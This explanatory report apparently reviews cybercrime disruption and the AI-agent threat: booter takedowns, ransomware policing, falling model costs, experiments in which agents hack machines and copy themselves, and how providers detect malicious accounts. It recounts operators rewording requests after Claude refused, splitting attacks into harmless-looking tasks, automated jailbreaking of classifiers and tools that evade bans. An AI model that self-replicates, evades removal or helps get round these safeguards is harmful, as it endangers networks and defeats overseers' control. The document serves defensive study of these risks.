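| Police take down Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
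| The FBI seizes 15 booter domains and arrests three operators, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Police take down booters, December 2022 | 20 to 40% | About six weeks | Light Blue Touchpaper |
| Police take down booters, May 2023 | Almost none | None | Light Blue Touchpaper |

Closing a marketplace did more lasting good than taking down the biggest seller. The marketplace was a section of HackForums where customers could find and compare booters, which are services that sell denial-of-service attacks. The forum's owner shut it after a telephone call with an FBI agent. When police took down Webstresser, the biggest seller, its customers could go elsewhere. Attacks on the Netherlands, whose police had led that operation, rose by 146%, presumably in revenge. News of convictions had no consistent effect.

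One weakness of the study is that Collier and colleagues found the unusual falls first and then matched them to known events. With so many arrests and sentences in the period, some matches could be coincidence, so the researchers are cautious about cause and effect. Differences between countries strengthen their case, since the Webstresser takedown was followed by falls in much of Europe and the United States but by no significant fall in Russia.

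The effect of a British advertising campaign is easier to judge, because attacks in the United States provide a rough comparison. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency paid for Google ads warning young people in the UK who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks had been growing in both countries in 2017. During the campaign they stopped growing in Britain and grew faster in the United States. Many young users apparently believed that booting was more or less legal, and learning otherwise put some of them off. A similar warning might discourage a curious teenager from pointing an agent at a stranger's network, but not an intelligence agency, which already knows the law.

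More recent operations have had mixed results. *Taking Down Booters*, a post on the security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, gives the figures for 2022 and 2023 and reports that the two major booters survived both waves. The police had also set up fake booters to make customers worry about whom they were paying. That may harm the market in ways that attack counts don't capture.

The March 2026 operation against the four Mirai-type botnets is harder to assess. Cloudflare (2026), which protects websites from DDoS attacks, blocked 130 attacks of more than a terabit per second in the first quarter of the year, 805 in the second and 251 in the third. Cloudflare's next quarterly report (2026) suggests that law enforcement may have caused the fall in the third quarter. The operation seems an unlikely explanation, because attacks rose sixfold before they fell, and 251 is still nearly double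 the first-quarter number. Cloudflare also blocked 57 petabytes of Mirai traffic in August, about a fifth of the network-level attack traffic it stopped that quarter.

### Following the money

Some researchers thought it was a mistake to concentrate on servers. Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told USENIX, a computing association, that he had been reading a history of the war on drugs. Efforts to reduce supply had failed partly because officials didn't understand the economics of the trade well, and he thought security researchers knew just as little about online crime.

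*Click Trajectories* (2011), a study by Levchenko, Pitsillidis, Savage and colleagues, therefore traced spam all the way to the sale. The researchers collected three months of spam, followed its links to the shops behind them, and made more than a hundred purchases to see which banks took the money. A handful of banks handled the payments for 95% of the drugs, replica goods and software that the spam advertised. A spammer could replace a blocked web address in minutes for a few dollars, but finding another bank that would accept card payments for fake watches took longer and cost more. In a 2016 summary on his blog, Adrian Colyer wrote that the study points to talking to the banks as the way to stop spam.

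The study identified a weak point but did not test what would happen if someone attacked it. Evidence on that comes from booters. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, the operators turned to bitcoin, but their revenue still fell. Collier and colleagues cite an analysis of a leaked database from vDOS, a leading booter. It found that only 11% of customers who had paid through PayPal switched to bitcoin. Even so, vDOS probably remained profitable until the police arrested the men who ran it.

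This pressure works best on casual customers, who will give up if buying becomes a nuisance. Ransomware victims, by contrast, have strong reasons to work out how to pay in cryptocurrency, and the criminals may even help them.

### Breaking trust in LockBit

Ransomware gangs are difficult to study because many victims keep quiet. Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues assessed five types of police action using the gangs' leak sites, where gangs publish victims' names or data to pressure them. The method covers many gangs at once, but a victim who pays quickly may never appear on a leak site. A fall in listings could therefore mean fewer attacks or more victims paying quickly.

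Police from several countries seized LockBit's servers in February 2024 and took further action in May. A year later, somebody leaked a database from the group's new version, LockBit 4.0, giving outsiders a rare view of its operations. *From Lamborghinis to Ladas* uses the leak to examine how the business was doing. One measure of LockBit's ability to turn attacks into money had fallen to 11.5%, less than a quarter of its earlier level. The group survived the police operation, but as a much worse business. Affiliates need to trust that LockBit will pay them and keep their identities secret, and replacing the servers doesn't restore that trust.

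Police operations against other gangs had different aims. *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, by Smeets, MacColl and colleagues, compares the action against LockBit with action against REvil, Emotet and Hive, and warns against mistaking publicity for impact. Police took over Emotet's servers in January 2021, but it was back by November. The FBI spent about seven months secretly inside Hive's network and passed decryption keys to hundreds of victims, who could then recover their files without paying. That helped the victims whether or not Hive's members later joined other gangs.

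Paul Foster of the National Crime Agency, which led the police operation against LockBit, told Computer Weekly that ransomware had been growing quickly before the operation and had since levelled off. He also credited other police operations and greater awareness among businesses, and he expected attacks to rise again unless the disruption continued. Foster has an interest in the operation's success, but his expectation fits the evidence from spam and booters.

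### How far agents resemble older malware

Several of these patterns have already reappeared. Other attackers have adopted GTG-1002's methods, as they did Mirai's. Ready-made scaffolds such as PentAGI spare people the work of building an attack agent, much as virus kits did for viruses. The trade in stolen model access resembles the older trade in infected computers. WormGPT closed within weeks of becoming famous, and other sellers took over its name. A provider that bans a group of attackers should expect some of them to return, and can reasonably judge the ban by how much harm it prevents before they do.

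Each camera Mirai infected made the botnet stronger at almost no expense to its operator, because Mirai used the camera's own electricity and internet connection. But an AI agent needs a model for every step, and its operator has to pay for, run or steal one. Unless an AI-driven worm can run a capable model on the machines it infects, it can't spread as cheaply as Mirai did, which should keep some hobbyists out.

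Agents make defense harder because they can work around obstacles. The version of Mirai that exploited Deutsche Telekom's routers could not adapt when the company patched them. An agent that meets a patched flaw can look for another way in, much as JADEPUFFER's agent switched methods after a failed step. A patch still closes that flaw to every attacker, but it is less likely to end a whole campaign.

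Dependence on a few providers is the most hopeful difference, because it puts those providers in a position similar to that of the banks in *Click Trajectories*. Providers can see more than the banks could, because the requests pass through their systems. But a banned customer can often open a new account or buy a stolen one faster than a spammer could find a new bank.

Open-weight models may weaken this pressure, just as cryptocurrency weakened pressure on payments. The vDOS figures suggest that many casual users would not switch to a less convenient alternative. BOSSAI's operator did switch, and accepted worse results from abliterated models.

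## How does growing AI capability change the threat?

AI progress changes the threat in two ways. The best-equipped attackers become able to do things that nobody could do before, and existing abilities become cheap enough for more people to use. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown called the first the performance effect and the second the access effect. They were writing about the cost of training models, but the same reasoning applies to the cost of running them.

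The performance effect makes the strongest projects more likely to succeed, and the access effect increases the number of projects. Both raise the chance that at least one project succeeds. GTG-20006, the suspected Russian group whose agents repaired their own malware, is mostly an example of the performance effect. The hacktivist who stole 140,000 records from European political organisations worked alone and is probably an example of the access effect.

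Very few organisations can afford to train the most advanced AI models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. The companies that can pay for this are therefore usually the first to learn what a new model can do. Pilz, Heim and Brown saw this as an opportunity, because it leaves some time to prepare before a dangerous ability spreads.

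### The falling price of a fixed ability

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, or standard tests, in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell much faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

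Suppose an attack needs $10,000 worth of model use today. If that cost fell 13-fold a year, the attack would cost about $770 in a year and $59 in two. An attack that only a well-funded gang would pay for today would then be within a teenager's budget.

Roodman and Bye found, however, that the cost of a newly reached level of performance falls about 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest this is because companies can charge extra for something new until competitors catch up. If attacks follow the same pattern, their cost will fall fastest soon after a new model makes them possible, when defenders have had the least time to respond.

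Other researchers have found slower price declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected prices from 86 providers for 3,208 models, adjusted them for quality, and found that they fell roughly twofold a year.

| Estimate | Fall per year | $10,000 job after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | 13-fold | $770 | $59 |
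| *The Price of Progress*, upper figure | 10-fold | $1,000 | $100 |
| *The Price of Progress*, lower figure | 5-fold | $2,000 | $400 |
| Zhu, adjusted for quality | About 2-fold | $4,800 | $2,300 |
| Zhu, per completed task | None | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The last row seems inconsistent with the others. Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text, and newer models write a lot of intermediate reasoning before they answer. Zhu found that the number of tokens per task had risen faster than the price of a token had fallen. The results probably differ partly because Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest model that could reach a score, while Zhu's index covers the whole market. An attacker who looks for the cheapest option and accepts last year's abilities would do better on cost than Zhu's figures suggest.

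### Why attacks may not get cheaper as fast

None of the benchmarks that Roodman and Bye used involved breaking into computer systems. Benchmark questions also have known answers, whereas an agent inside a stranger's network has to try things, check whether they worked and start again when they didn't. One reader of their article argued that, in ordinary business use, the cost of completed and checked work probably falls much more slowly than the cost of a benchmark score.

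Attackers also have expenses that cheaper models don't reduce. Suppose only $4,000 of the $10,000 attack goes on the model, and the rest pays for stolen passwords, servers and people's time. If the model's cost falls 13-fold each year, the attack still costs about $6,300 after one year and $6,020 after two, and further price cuts make almost no difference. JADEPUFFER's operator, for example, supplied the victim, the servers and probably an administrator's password. These expenses will fall only if agents learn to do those jobs too.

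Some criminals steal their access to AI models, so the price of a model hardly matters to them. They are limited by how many working API keys they can find and how long the keys last. Cheaper models still help them, because they can run more attacks on a stolen account before its owner notices the bill.

### How far open-weight models lag

Even at a lower price, the buyer still has to go through a provider, who can refuse requests or close the account. Once an open-weight model has the same ability, the buyer can run it without a provider. In the latest estimate, Casper and colleagues (2026) put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the skill. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that even the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card were at most a year behind.

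In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws by itself. If the lag for this skill is within the usual range, people will be able to download a comparable model roughly between July 2026 and April 2027.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Developers may tune open models for popular benchmarks, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. But a good scaffold can make up for a weaker model, which would make the practical gap smaller than the benchmarks suggest. BOSSAI's operator, with a poor scaffold and not enough hardware, got much less out of open-weight models than a skilled team would have.

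Even if the lag stays constant, open-weight models keep improving, so a network that can withstand the best one available one year may not withstand the next year's. The best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

### An agent that copies itself

Someone who runs an open-weight model still needs hardware. Malware has long used its victims' hardware, and two experiments in 2026 tested whether agents could do the same.

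In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research told an agent to break into another computer and set up a working copy of an AI model there, along with the scaffold and this same instruction. The researchers built the target with one easy security flaw and didn't tell the agent what it was. A run counted as a success if the copied model answered a request.

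The open-weight models, all Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models copied a Qwen model instead, because their developers keep their parameters secret. Their results show how well a stronger model can carry out the steps, but not that Claude or GPT could escape from its developer.

| Model | Released | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
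|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open-weight | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Open-weight | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open-weight | 33% | 27% |

Air and colleagues emphasise the success rates without refusals, which are the relevant figures for someone who can remove a model's refusals or reword the request. The last column is closer to what a careless operator would get. In this test, GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time and the largest Qwen model 62% of the time. The same Qwen model never refused in a later test with another target, so refusals were an unreliable obstacle.

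The Claude results are a strong example of the performance effect, but most of the improvement was in routine setup work rather than hacking. Opus 4 took full control of the target in every run, then failed to get the copied model working. Opus 4.6 was about as good at breaking in and far better at installing and starting the software. Agents in general are getting better at such work because ordinary customers want it done.

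The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. In an isolated setup, excluding refusals, the largest Qwen model succeeded in 9% of runs at the second target and 6% at the third. They then used the smaller Qwen3.6-27B to attack rented machines in the United States, Finland and India, starting from one in Canada. It copied itself to all three in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. Air and colleagues stopped it there, although the last copy could still continue. This shows that such spread is possible, but a single chain is little evidence of how often it would work.

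A worm keeps growing only if each copy makes, on average, more than one new copy. At a success rate of 33%, each copy would need to attack more than three suitable targets, and at 6%, about 17. The experiment always supplied the next target, but on the real internet an agent would have to find computers that are reachable, poorly protected and equipped with GPUs, the expensive chips that run AI models. Air and colleagues think finding such machines is probably the main obstacle. The experiment's targets also had no active defences and stored login details where real websites rarely keep them.

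Hardware is no longer a serious barrier. Renting enough to run one of the smaller Qwen models cost $1 to $2 an hour. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while a typical company took ten days to notice an intruder, a figure Air and colleagues cite from a 2024 industry report. Moving such large files leaves visible traces, but firms that work with AI move large models every day.

### A worm that adapts to each machine

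*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that needed only some of its captured machines to run its AI model. It could use the model from the other machines, so they didn't need GPUs. The researchers who built the worm, mostly at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, have not published the code or the details needed to rebuild it.

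The test network imitated a company's and had 33 virtual machines, including servers, office computers and internet-connected devices. Each had at least one known type of weakness. The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025, small enough to run on a single GPU, for its reasoning. Guan and colleagues released the worm 15 times and let it run for seven days each time without help. They checked the machines directly rather than relying on the worm's own records, because a worm that can rewrite its code can also falsify its records.

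On average, the worm took full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network. Fewer than half of its attempts to exploit a machine worked. Most failures came from badly written attack code, although the worm had usually identified the right weakness. It spread as far as it did because its copies kept returning to machines where others had failed.

Guan and colleagues also included three machines with flaws that became public only after the model's training ended. With access to the published warnings, the worm succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts on these machines. Unlike a conventional worm, this one could use a new flaw as soon as somebody described it, which leaves companies less time to install updates.

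Guan and colleagues argue that each new infection costs the attacker nothing, as with older worms, because the victims supply the computing power. In the main runs, however, the model ran on the laboratory's shared GPUs. In a separate test, the worm succeeded in setting up the model on a captured machine with a GPU in about 69% of 32 attempts. These results are good evidence that each part works, but an outbreak running entirely on stolen hardware would be harder to sustain than the main results suggest.

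The network was also very easy to attack. It had no antivirus software or active firewall, every machine could reach every other, and each had at least one flaw. Even so, the worm took about five days to reach half of the network. WannaCry, a conventional worm, hit hundreds of thousands of computers within days in 2017. The AI worm is slow because it has to analyse each machine, and a watchful company would have had plenty of time to notice its conspicuous behaviour. Faster models would shorten that time, and a criminal, unlike the researchers, would have reasons to hide the worm.

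The two experiments show that an agent doesn't have to depend on a provider or on hardware its operator pays for. They are much weaker evidence about how far a self-copying agent would spread on the real internet, because neither included a defender trying to stop it.

### Official tests

Air and colleagues cite figures from AISI, a British government body, showing that success in self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. AISI saw no model try to copy itself without being asked. This is reassuring about accidents, but it doesn't reduce the risk from operators who tell an agent to copy itself.

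AISI also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to carry out an entire attack. Mythos Preview completed the attack on a range called Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, and every other model failed all ten, according to second-hand notes on jc-aiwiki about a review by Epoch AI. The notes also report that Mythos Preview exploited every flaw tested in a benchmark drawn from 405 cryptocurrency programs that thieves had attacked.

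A success rate of three in ten is quite good for an attacker, who can usually try again, though it would be poor for a bank's payment system. The result also shows why a single pass mark for "autonomous hacking" is misleading, since a model that never finishes an attack can be followed by a release that sometimes does.

In June 2026, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that assumptions about risk can go out of date "in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026).

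### Has greater ability led to more harm?

Until the autumn of 2026, sceptics had a good case. Epoch AI's June review of the Mythos models noted their argument that no catastrophe had followed the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* reports that polls taken in June and September found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. Such polls can miss small changes, and they don't count attacks on companies that customers never hear about.

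*Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, describes a survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms. Most reported a dramatic rise in break-ins in October 2026, and many put the increase between 30% and 100%. Kroll recorded 72% more incidents than in October 2025, LevelBlue 60% more and Booz Allen Hamilton 27% more. Sygnia, an Israeli firm, turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had in the first half of the year.

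Not every firm saw this. Sophos and Huntress had about as many incidents as a year earlier, though Sophos billed 23% more hours. Rapid7 had 41% more incidents but no increase in severe ones, and its vice president Christiaan Beek was wary of the idea that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders. The access effect would produce roughly the pattern Rapid7 saw, since many of the new attackers would have modest skills and modest targets.

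The survey is stronger evidence that October was a bad month for attacks than that AI was the cause. A victim that one firm turns away will call another, so requests for help can rise faster than attacks. The firms also sell protection, so they have an interest in the threat looking serious. A count of incidents doesn't show which attackers used AI. Still, the British prime minister said that an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had used AI, and Canada's government said the same of attacks on its digital infrastructure, according to Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*. Experts also linked AI to the attacks, and Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, describes hackers turning into "AI agent babysitters".

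Sygnia's chief executive, Guy Segal, said that when one American company agreed to pay its attackers, the gang replied, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently." The gang could apparently break into companies faster than it could collect the money. If that is common, human work now limits extortion, and cheaper models will increase the number of victims more than criminals' income.

### What defenders gain

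Defenders can use the same models, and they have some advantages. They can openly ask a provider for help, read their own software's code, and fix a flaw once for everyone who installs the update. They can also get access to new models first. After announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic set up a project called Glasswing, with up to $100 million in model use, so that the makers of important software could look for flaws before attackers had comparable models.

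Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 serious vulnerabilities published by notable organisations in June, more than three times the highest monthly number before the announcement. Some of that increase reflects how much money was spent looking for flaws, so it isn't purely a measure of how good the models are.

The French technology site Clubic reported in November 2026 that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been publicly recorded that year, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

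If the share of flaws that attackers exploit holds at 1.4%, they are exploiting about twice as many as before, since 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400 and 1.4% of the 2025 total is less than 700. A steady share therefore doesn't prove that the increase in flaws is harmless, as people sometimes assume. The increase is still partly good news, because defenders are finding and publishing many flaws that attackers would otherwise have kept for themselves. But attackers could exploit more of the recent ones later.

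Finding a flaw can itself cause trouble. On 21 October several European governments took websites offline after researchers used AI to find old weaknesses in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, describes one PHP flaw as a decade old. Once it was finally found, everybody had to deal with it within a few days.

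Johnson (2026) reports in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* that experts think familiar security measures can largely control the risk from hacking agents. The worm experiment partly supports this, because the worm depended on weak passwords, old software and a network without internal barriers, all of which companies know how to fix. But companies knew how to fix these weaknesses before AI too, and they are still common.

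The balance between attack and defense will probably differ between organizations. A large software company with its own security team and early access to the best models may end up safer than it was in 2024. A school or small hospital that can't install updates quickly is likely to become less safe, even if its software has fewer flaws. The longer open-weight models take to match a new frontier model, the more flaws defenders can fix before they do.

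### From computers to mass casualties

Killing large numbers of people with a biological or chemical weapon takes physical work that stealing data does not. An AI agent would need someone to obtain materials, do the laboratory work, produce enough of the weapon and release it effectively. Even Aum Shinrikyo's trained scientists fell far short of killing people on that scale. A more capable model could give better advice, but people would still have to do the physical work. An agent could hire people for some of these steps, though it would have to pay them, and any of them might become suspicious or make a mistake.

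Robots and other weapons have physical limits. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) point out that a drone out of human control soon runs out of fuel or ammunition. They compare a single rogue weapon to an industrial accident. Nuclear-armed states have also said they want to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions.

Software has no such limits, so Dubber and Lazar think the most plausible route to catastrophe is an attack on electricity, fuel and water. They expect states to build agents for such attacks, because threatening one puts strong pressure on other states, and to deploy them before testing them properly. Small states might want an agent that would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed their government. If such an agent spread out of control, it would already have the skills and targets for an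 attack on infrastructure.

This argument is serious and requires no exotic advance in AI, but it has gaps. Taking over a utility's office computers is easier than damaging its equipment, which varies from site to site and often has mechanical safety devices. Staff can switch to manual control, and repair crews can replace parts. To cause mass deaths, a blackout would have to last long enough, over a wide enough area, for hospitals and water supplies to fail, and an attacker would have to keep defeating the repairs. Among other remedies, Dubber and Lazar themselves propose this kind of resilience, including non-digital backups for essential services.

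In 2025, agents were judged to be weakest at the final stage of an attack, when the intruder decides what to do with its access. That judgement is now somewhat out of date, because JADEPUFFER's agent encrypted and destroyed a victim's data in 2026. But the agent was following a familiar criminal plan, and a person had chosen the target.

### What a ChaosGPT-style order would need

ChaosGPT's model complied with its order but had almost none of the abilities needed to carry it out. Agents have since gained some of those abilities. They can also finish longer tasks alone, and the length of those tasks was doubling about every four months in early 2026, according to figures from the research organisation METR that Air and colleagues cite.

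The operator of an agent given a similar order today would first need a strong model that obeys it before the order became dangerous. The best models refuse many such requests, and their providers can cut off the user. Open-weight models without refusals are weaker. Each new generation of open-weight models loosens this limit, because the danger depends on how capable the model itself is, however far ahead the best models are by then.

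The agent would also have to survive for weeks against people trying to remove it. It would need to find its own machines, hide, and replace copies faster than defenders deleted them. The 2026 experiments stopped well short of this. A patient and skilled operator who stayed involved could help with all of these tasks, so their agent would become dangerous earlier than one that somebody starts as a joke and forgets.

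The agent would also need to make good decisions when its goal is vague. "Destroy humanity" is much harder to carry out than "encrypt this company's files", because the agent has to work out every intermediate aim and has no way to check most of them. Given that goal, ChaosGPT searched for famous bombs. The agent that Symantec caught had instructions to choose its own victims, but for an ordinary purpose, and nobody has seen it succeed.

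Finally, the agent would need a way to turn control of computers into physical harm on a huge scale. This condition has changed least since 2023, and it is the one on which evidence from hacking tests is least useful.

An agent ordered to destroy humanity could fail at this last step and still do a great deal of damage. If it could spread like Guan and colleagues' worm, but through defended networks, it might leave thousands of hospitals, councils and small companies without working computers. An agent built for theft would usually go no further than taking what it could sell. The clearest sign that an agent could spread through defended networks would be an open-weight model that regularly completed tests like Cooling Tower while human defenders were trying to stop it.

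## How well can AI companies detect malicious agents on their own services?

AI companies catch many of the malicious agents that run on their services, but nobody knows what share. A provider can sometimes notice an attack before there is a victim. But malicious accounts are a tiny minority among millions, and honest security workers make many of the same requests.

### Refusals

The model is the first obstacle, because developers train it to decline harmful requests. A refusal takes effect immediately and needs no human, but the user often rephrases the request. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking operator who used Claude to run propaganda through a radio station in the Central African Republic. The operator asked Claude to name real people as militants, which could have led security forces to act against them. Claude refused, so the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources.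 When Claude objected to scoring the station's staff on their politics, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and kept the scores.

Other attackers invent a respectable reason for their requests in advance. Google found in 2025 that some posed as students or researchers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a group that told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor and look for flaws in routers, a prompt that an honest auditor might also write.

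A model can also refuse only part of a request. According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), a user asked ChatGPT to design a system for monitoring "key persons" on social media. The model gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but did not suggest ways to collect it.

The model usually has access to only one conversation and cannot check who is using it. GTG-1002 exploited this by splitting its attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Providers therefore add checks outside the conversation.

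### Classifiers and probes

A classifier is a separate AI system that estimates whether requests and replies belong to a forbidden category. A probe makes a similar estimate from the numerical activity inside the main model, which may reveal what a request is about even when the wording is innocent. Both can work in real time, so the provider can block a request, pass it to a weaker model, or flag the account for review.

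Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic's most capable models now have safeguards that block requests for ransomware or mass data theft as they arrive. The company also extended its classifiers and probes to cover the behaviour it had found among the most dangerous of 832 banned accounts.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, shows how hard it is to decide what to block. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories:

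- Prohibited uses, such as ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems, help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual uses include penetration testing and writing code that exploits a flaw. Professionals do this work every day, but Fable's classifiers are meant to block it.
- Low-risk dual uses include scanning public systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find. The classifiers allow many of these requests but still block a large fraction.
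- Benign uses, such as fixing known flaws and studying malware, should go through.

Anthropic deliberately sets its cyber classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, because a looser setting would let through more of the dangerous ones. It calls these requests the "safety margin", and made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The classifiers don't cover fraud that involves no malware, so readers can infer little about scams from the figures for cyber safeguards.

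In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5's safeguards blocked every offensive cyber task when nobody tried to evade them, according to SC Media. Anthropic then gave an automated attacker 400 turns of conversation to attempt such tasks and let it return to an earlier point when the safeguards blocked it. The attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model that was also on general sale. That is a large improvement, but Anthropic cautions that most of the tasks were simple and unlike real attacks. A 5.4% success rate is also enough for an attacker with time and many accounts, unless failed attempts lead to a ban.

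Anthropic also invites outside researchers to report jailbreaks, and has proposed a scale from 0 to 4 for rating their severity. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious just before then, but would score zero today because every scanner can find Log4Shell.

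### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 99% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the innocent ones. It flags 99 malicious accounts and about 10,000 innocent ones, so only about 1% of the flagged accounts are malicious. Even an accurate test can produce far more false alarms than real finds when it looks for something very rare, which is known as the base-rate problem.

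Suppose the provider runs a second check on the flagged accounts that is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the first. It would still flag 98 of the 99 malicious accounts but only about 10 of the 10,000 innocent ones, so about 91% of the remaining flags would be correct. At 15 minutes per flag, human review would fall from about 2,500 hours to 27.

The second check is much less useful if it repeats the mistakes of the first. An honest penetration tester writes attack code, so a second classifier that also looks for attack code will probably flag the same person again. If the second classifier wrongly flags one in ten of the innocent accounts that reach it, about 1,000 false alarms remain.

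| Checks | Malicious accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99 | About 10,000 | 1% |
| Two, with independent mistakes | 98 | About 10 | 91% |
| Two, with overlapping mistakes | 98 | About 1,000 | 9% |

A good second check uses different evidence from the first, such as how the customer pays, where the requests come from, or whether other accounts share the same details.

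The figure of 100 malicious accounts is invented, and large providers probably have many more. If 10,000 of the 10 million accounts were malicious, about half of the flags from a single check would be correct. But agents make false alarms more likely, because one agent can send thousands of requests a day. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent requests at random, an honest account that sends 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. Providers therefore need to judge an account's behaviour over time.

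The accuracy a provider needs also depends on what it does after flagging a request. When Fable's classifiers flag one, Claude answers with Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to CSO. Most of the people affected are presumably innocent, but they still get an answer. Banning someone or reporting them to the police requires much better evidence.

### Linking accounts and investigating people

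Operators often spread their work across many accounts so that no single account looks very active. Providers therefore look for details the accounts share. In one case, an email address used to open a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. OpenAI (2025) banned that account and related ones. Their activity overlapped with that of publicly reported groups that targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry.

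Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation rather than banning them one at a time. It used this approach against Chinese AI companies that were collecting its models' answers in bulk, without permission, to train their own models, a practice known as illicit distillation. Alibaba's campaign, the largest Anthropic had measured, used thousands of fraudulent accounts and generated 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. Activity on that scale is conspicuous, but a small group of criminals using five accounts during ordinary working hours is much harder to detect.

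AI companies can detect some harm only by looking across accounts. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that the studio advertised as fully human. At least 25,000 users talked to them during two weeks in April 2026. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-play app, and Anthropic found that no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it.

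Human investigators then work out what the accounts are for and who runs them. Sometimes outsiders discover an operation first. All Eyes on Wagner, a group that investigates Russian influence in Africa, tipped off Anthropic about the radio station operation. Outside evidence is especially valuable because it doesn't depend on the provider's classifiers, which missed this operation.

### Bans and what follows them

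Banning an account stops the agent from using it, and the operator loses whatever they spent setting it up. Bans work best when the operator can't easily get another account. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

Smaller groups can buy or download similar help. Google describes software that registers accounts automatically, gets past bot checks, and cancels premium subscriptions right after opening them. Other tools combine Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind one connection, so an agent can keep working when one account is closed. Google suggests that providers look for the network traces these tools leave.

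Some malware can also keep working after a ban. PROMPTSPY, a malicious program for Android phones, used Gemini to work out which buttons to press on a victim's screen. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind it, but its makers had designed it to accept new Gemini keys without being reinstalled.

Bans still interrupt attacks in progress, and providers can use what they learn to improve their safeguards, as Anthropic and Google both report doing. But the number of bans is a poor measure of success, because a provider that bans the same operator ten times has a higher total than one that keeps the operator out.

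### What the companies publish and share

The companies' reports are hard to compare because each counts something different. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024, including networks used for scams, hacking, covert influence and surveillance. Its June 2026 report describes only two operations, both spreading political propaganda. Anthropic's September 2026 report is much more detailed on hacking and includes technical traces that other defenders can search for. The totals don't show which company detects abuse better, since a higher number can mean more abuse, better detection or a greater willingness to publish.

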